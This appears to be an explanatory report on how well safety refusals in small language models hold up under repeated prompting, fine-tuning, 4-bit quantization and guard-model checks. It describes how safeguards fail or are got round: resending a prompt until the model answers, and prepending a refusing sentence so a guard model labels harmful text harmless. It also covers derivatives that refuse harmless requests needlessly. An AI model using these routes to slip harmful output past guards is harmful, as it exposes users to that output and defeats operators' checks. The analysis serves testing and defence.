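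Small models seem to have many failures that an attacker could exploit by repeating a prompt. In all four of Larsen's models, prompts with higher compliance rates had less stable labels (rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70), so much of the compliance probably came from prompts that a model answered in some runs but not others.

### What testing can establish

Suppose a tester sends a prompt 100 times and the model refuses every time. If the model answers with probability $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is below 5% only when $p$ is above about 3%. The 100 refusals are therefore consistent with an answer rate of up to about 3%. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ runs without a failure is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

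| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the answer rate | Chance of an answer in 50 tries at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.005% |

An upper limit on the failure rate estimated by running one prompt repeatedly holds only for the wording, temperature and system message tested. If 100 different prompts are randomly sampled from a larger set and the model refuses each one in a single run, the average failure rate over that set is probably below 3%, but some prompts in the set could still fail every time.

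Judge error further raises the upper limit that clean runs can place on the rate of harmful responses. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, labelled 800 responses by hand and compared the labels with a judge model's. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of responses harmful, while the estimate from the human labels was 38.3%. Much of the gap came from responses that were cut off at the maximum length just as the model was starting to comply. If a judge catches only half of the harmful responses, the upper limit after 100 clean runs doubles from about 3% to about 6%.

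A useful test report would include the number of samples per prompt and the temperature. A few runs are usually enough to establish a prompt's majority label, but far too few to reveal a 2% answer rate. The report would also include separate rates for refusals, partial responses and compliance, and how often the judge missed harmful responses that a person found. It would list the worst prompts with their individual rates, because a user who wants an answer can keep using whichever prompt works.

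An invented example might read: "We sampled each of 500 prompts 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. The model refused 97% of the time, partly complied 2% and complied 1%. It complied with nine of the prompts in more than a fifth of their runs. The judge missed 12% of the compliant responses that people found." Reporting only the 97% refusal rate would hide the nine prompts that matter most.

### Who controls the model after release?

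A company that hosts a model chooses the temperature, sees the requests and can limit repeated attempts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, retrain or compress them. On a phone or laptop, the app's maker or the user decides which copy of the model to run.

The copy of a model that a user runs is often not the one the developer tested. Kaya notes that chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, which store each parameter as one of 16 values. Third parties often make these copies with a single command and usually check only whether the model is still capable.

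Retrained copies are common too. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Organisations that reuse these copies often don't know how their makers trained them.

Someone with the model's parameters can also remove refusals on purpose, for example by deleting the refusal direction. The next two groups of results concern unintended changes.

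### Ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two sets of ordinary questions and answers that contained nothing about safety. When sent 440 harmful requests, each fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of them than the original had.

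After four training passes through the same data with the same settings, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed. Compliance rose much less when the researchers trained it on its own answers to the same questions. They conclude that the new content or format of the answers weakened the refusals more than the mechanics of fine-tuning did.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a second study from Canada's National Research Council, found a less consistent effect. The researchers fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as school maths and reading comprehension. Harmful responses generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data, then less common again. By the end, only Llama 3.2 1B was more harmful on average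 than at the start. The two 8B models were about as safe as before, and Qwen3 4B was safer.

The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Fraser and colleagues counted fulfilled requests, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted responses that a guard model rated harmful. When the later study used both measures on Llama 3.2 1B, harmful responses often fell while compliance rose.

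Studies that fine-tune on the same data can also reach different conclusions about how much safety is lost. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against such damage, reports "substantial safety degradation" in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, and its rate of harmful responses rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%.

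The kind of training example may affect safety more than whether the example looks harmless. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), training on ordinary examples left a model's harm score practically unchanged (1.01 before and 1.00 after). But the model became less safe when it was trained to answer harmless requests that it had tended to refuse. This is awkward for developers because such training is also an obvious way to reduce over-refusal.

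Han and Takahashi tested derivatives that other people had already published. Eight derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's official chat version, with individual results ranging from 17.5 points lower to 6.2 points higher. The lowest score came from Meta's base model, which had no chat training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. The sample favoured well-documented derivatives and included some deliberately unsafe ones, so it doesn't show how a typical derivative behaves.

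Derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B were on average no less safe than the official version. Their main problem was that they refused harmless requests more often.

An operator can repair some of this without retraining. Han and Takahashi computed a safety direction from the official Llama chat model and added it to the derivatives as a small change to their parameters. This raised their average safety score by about 8.5 points, with little effect on needless refusals or general ability. The Qwen derivatives also became safer, but with larger side effects.

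### Compression

The average effect of 4-bit compression on refusals is small. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 520 plain harmful requests, and used human labels to correct the automatic ones. At full precision, the models refused about 63.6% of the requests and gave harmful responses to 28.0%. At 4 bits, refusals fell by 3.6 percentage points and harmful responses rose by 2.6.

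Individual models changed far more. In SmolLM2 1.7B, 28% of the prompts switched between refusal and non-refusal at 4 bits, and the refusal rate fell by 18.5 percentage points. Four of the eight models refused significantly less often, and none refused significantly more often.

Kaya found that reducing precision to 4 bits significantly changed how often two of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters complied with harmful requests, but in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. When Kaya supplied a compliant opening, Qwen 2.5 3B continued the harmful response 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, up from 18.0% at full precision, by the judge's count.

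To find out why, Kaya made other copies with random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. Refusals rose in some of these copies and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing the real rounding error reversed the estimated shift in refusals, and doubling the error made the shift larger. The change in refusals therefore depends on each copy's exact rounding errors, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently.

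Quality checks can miss these changes. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six models. In ten of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 11 to 68 points. The two largest falls were in Llama 3.2 1B, compressed with AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods.

Another common format, Q4_K_M, preserved refusals much better. It changed the refusal rate, as labelled by a judge model, by less than 3 points in each of Kadadekar's six models, and it produced no significant shift in either model that Kaya tested with it. Kaya still advises comparing every 4-bit copy with its original, or using 8 bits where there is enough memory. None of the 8-bit copies in Kaya's study had a significantly different refusal rate after correction for multiple tests.

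The operator can also compress the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) shows that the average refusal rate can be a misleading measure of the effect. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, but the model answered 15.2% of the prompts it had refused before.

Those prompts make up about 9.6% of the whole set, so the model must have started refusing about another 8.4% that it used to answer. Some of these switches may be noise near the decision boundary. Even 8-bit compression changed 3% to 10% of Kaya's labels without moving the overall rate. With a 2-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 93.1% to 40.6%, which is too large a drop to be explained by such noise.

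### Guard models

An operator can use a classifier to check requests before the chat model responds, or to check responses before the user sees them. Other safeguards, such as Latent Guard, refusal-gated decoding and training for safe completions, work inside the chat model or change how it responds.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* gives recent results for nine guard models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On WildGuardTest, a set of 1,688 prompts with responses, the guards flagged between 62% and 81% of the harmful responses. The most sensitive, Qwen3Guard 8B, missed almost one in five. Its published scores imply that it also flagged about 5% of the harmless responses.

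In the same paper, the researchers added a short refusing sentence to harmful responses without changing the harmful content. When the sentence came at the start, at least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard 7B's verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the harmful responses. Three control sentences that did not refuse had this effect on only 0.7%.

The guard's training data is a likely explanation. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful", so a guard can do well in training by detecting refusal wording instead of assessing the content. For two guards trained on more varied safe responses, a refusing sentence changed the verdict only slightly more often than a control sentence did.

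In all three families the researchers compared, the smaller guard's failure rate was 6.3 to 7.5 percentage points higher than the larger guard's, averaged over two datasets and three positions in the response. The larger guard did worse in two of the individual tests, however. The smaller guards' higher average failure rate is a particular problem for phones, where only a small guard may fit in memory.

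The researchers also found that switching off a small set of internal components in each of seven guards cut their average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on their ordinary accuracy.

Small chat models sometimes write this kind of misleading response without an inserted sentence. Wang and colleagues noticed models that began to refuse and then complied, and Kaya saw the same in many of the compressed Qwen 2.5 3B's responses. A guard model could therefore be weakest when the chat model's own refusal has just failed. This is an inference, because the guard-model tests used inserted sentences rather than responses that went wrong on their own.

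### Why two layers can help less than expected

If a model answers a harmful request with probability $a$, and the guard misses a share $b$ of those answers, the chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is $ab$. Here $b$ has to be measured on the answers this model gives, and it may be much higher than the guard's miss rate on a benchmark.

As an invented example, suppose the model answers 2% of the time and the guard misses 20% of harmful responses in general. The table shows the results if the guard also misses 20% of this model's answers, and if it misses 80% of them because both models tend to fail on the same requests.

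| Protection | Harmful answers that get through | Chance of at least one in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 2.0% | 64% |
| Guard that misses 80% of these answers | 1.6% | 55% |
| Guard that misses 20% of these answers | 0.4% | 18% |

A guard model and the chat model it protects may make the same errors if they have a common origin. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so it may misread some of the same requests as a Llama chat model. How often this happens is an open question.

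If an input guard always gives the same verdict on the same text, a request that gets past it once will get past it every time the user resends it. An output guard checks a new response each time, so it may still catch a harmful one on a later try, but each try also gives the user another chance to get one through.

Limits on repeated requests don't depend on understanding the text, so they should fail for different reasons than a language model does. This makes them a useful addition to a guard model, but only on a service that the operator runs, because someone who runs the model on their own computer can switch off all of these layers.

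### What does a failed refusal give away?

There is a reasonable case for relying on refusals alone. Even the very small models that Abbas and colleagues tested refused nearly two thirds of plain harmful requests, and Larsen's models of 7 to 12 billion parameters refused 79% to 93%. Refusals also work offline and need no second model or extra memory.

Safety refusals can also block harmless requests. At full precision, the models Abbas and colleagues tested refused between 2.0% and 45.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. Those prompts are designed to look harmful, so needless refusals should be rarer in everyday use.

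Another argument, supported by several findings, is that a small model reveals little useful information when it fails to refuse. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, 36.4% of full-precision responses weren't refusals, but only 28.0% were harmful, so nearly a quarter of the non-refusals were harmless. Fraser and colleagues describe a response from a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B that counted as fulfilling a request for hate speech but was essentially harmless.

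A model can even get a high harm score because its responses are incoherent. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions, its measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27% to 49%. But training on short answers had led the model to respond to harmful requests with largely incoherent text, often a single letter, and the guard model labelled many of these responses unsafe.

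However, the fine-tuned Mistral 7B wrote some highly toxic text, even though its responses were fairly low in toxicity on average. Hate speech, threats and scam messages require fluent writing more than expert knowledge, so a model that knows little chemistry may still write them well.

A model can also refuse much less often without writing any worse. In Kadadekar's tests, the two compression methods that cut Llama 3.2 1B's refusals by more than 60 points raised its text-quality score by about 8 points. The score measures similarity to reference texts, so it doesn't show whether the model's harmful answers were accurate.

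None of these researchers tested whether someone could act on the answers, and Abbas and colleagues limited their models' answers to 64 tokens. The argument is plausible for technical harms and the weakest models, but it is unproven, and it gets weaker as small models become more capable.

### Where refusals are enough

A developer can reasonably rely on refusals alone when a wrong answer would do little damage and users have little reason to keep trying for one. Examples include an offline app that tidies up notes or suggests recipes, and a company's internal tool for drafting routine letters. The developer should still test the exact copy of the model that the app will run, at the temperature it will use.

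Refusals alone are not enough where a single answer could cause serious harm, as with weapons or malware, because a user can try many times and needs to succeed only once. A service open to anonymous users needs at least a limit on repeated requests and a check on the responses.

Children and people in crisis may mean no harm, but they need more protection because the first bad response could hurt them. If the model can send emails or run commands, a failed refusal may lead directly to an action, so the operator has to restrict what the model can do.

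For an open-weight model, refusals can't keep dangerous knowledge from someone determined to get it. The developer has to decide before release whether it is acceptable for anyone to have a copy that doesn't refuse.
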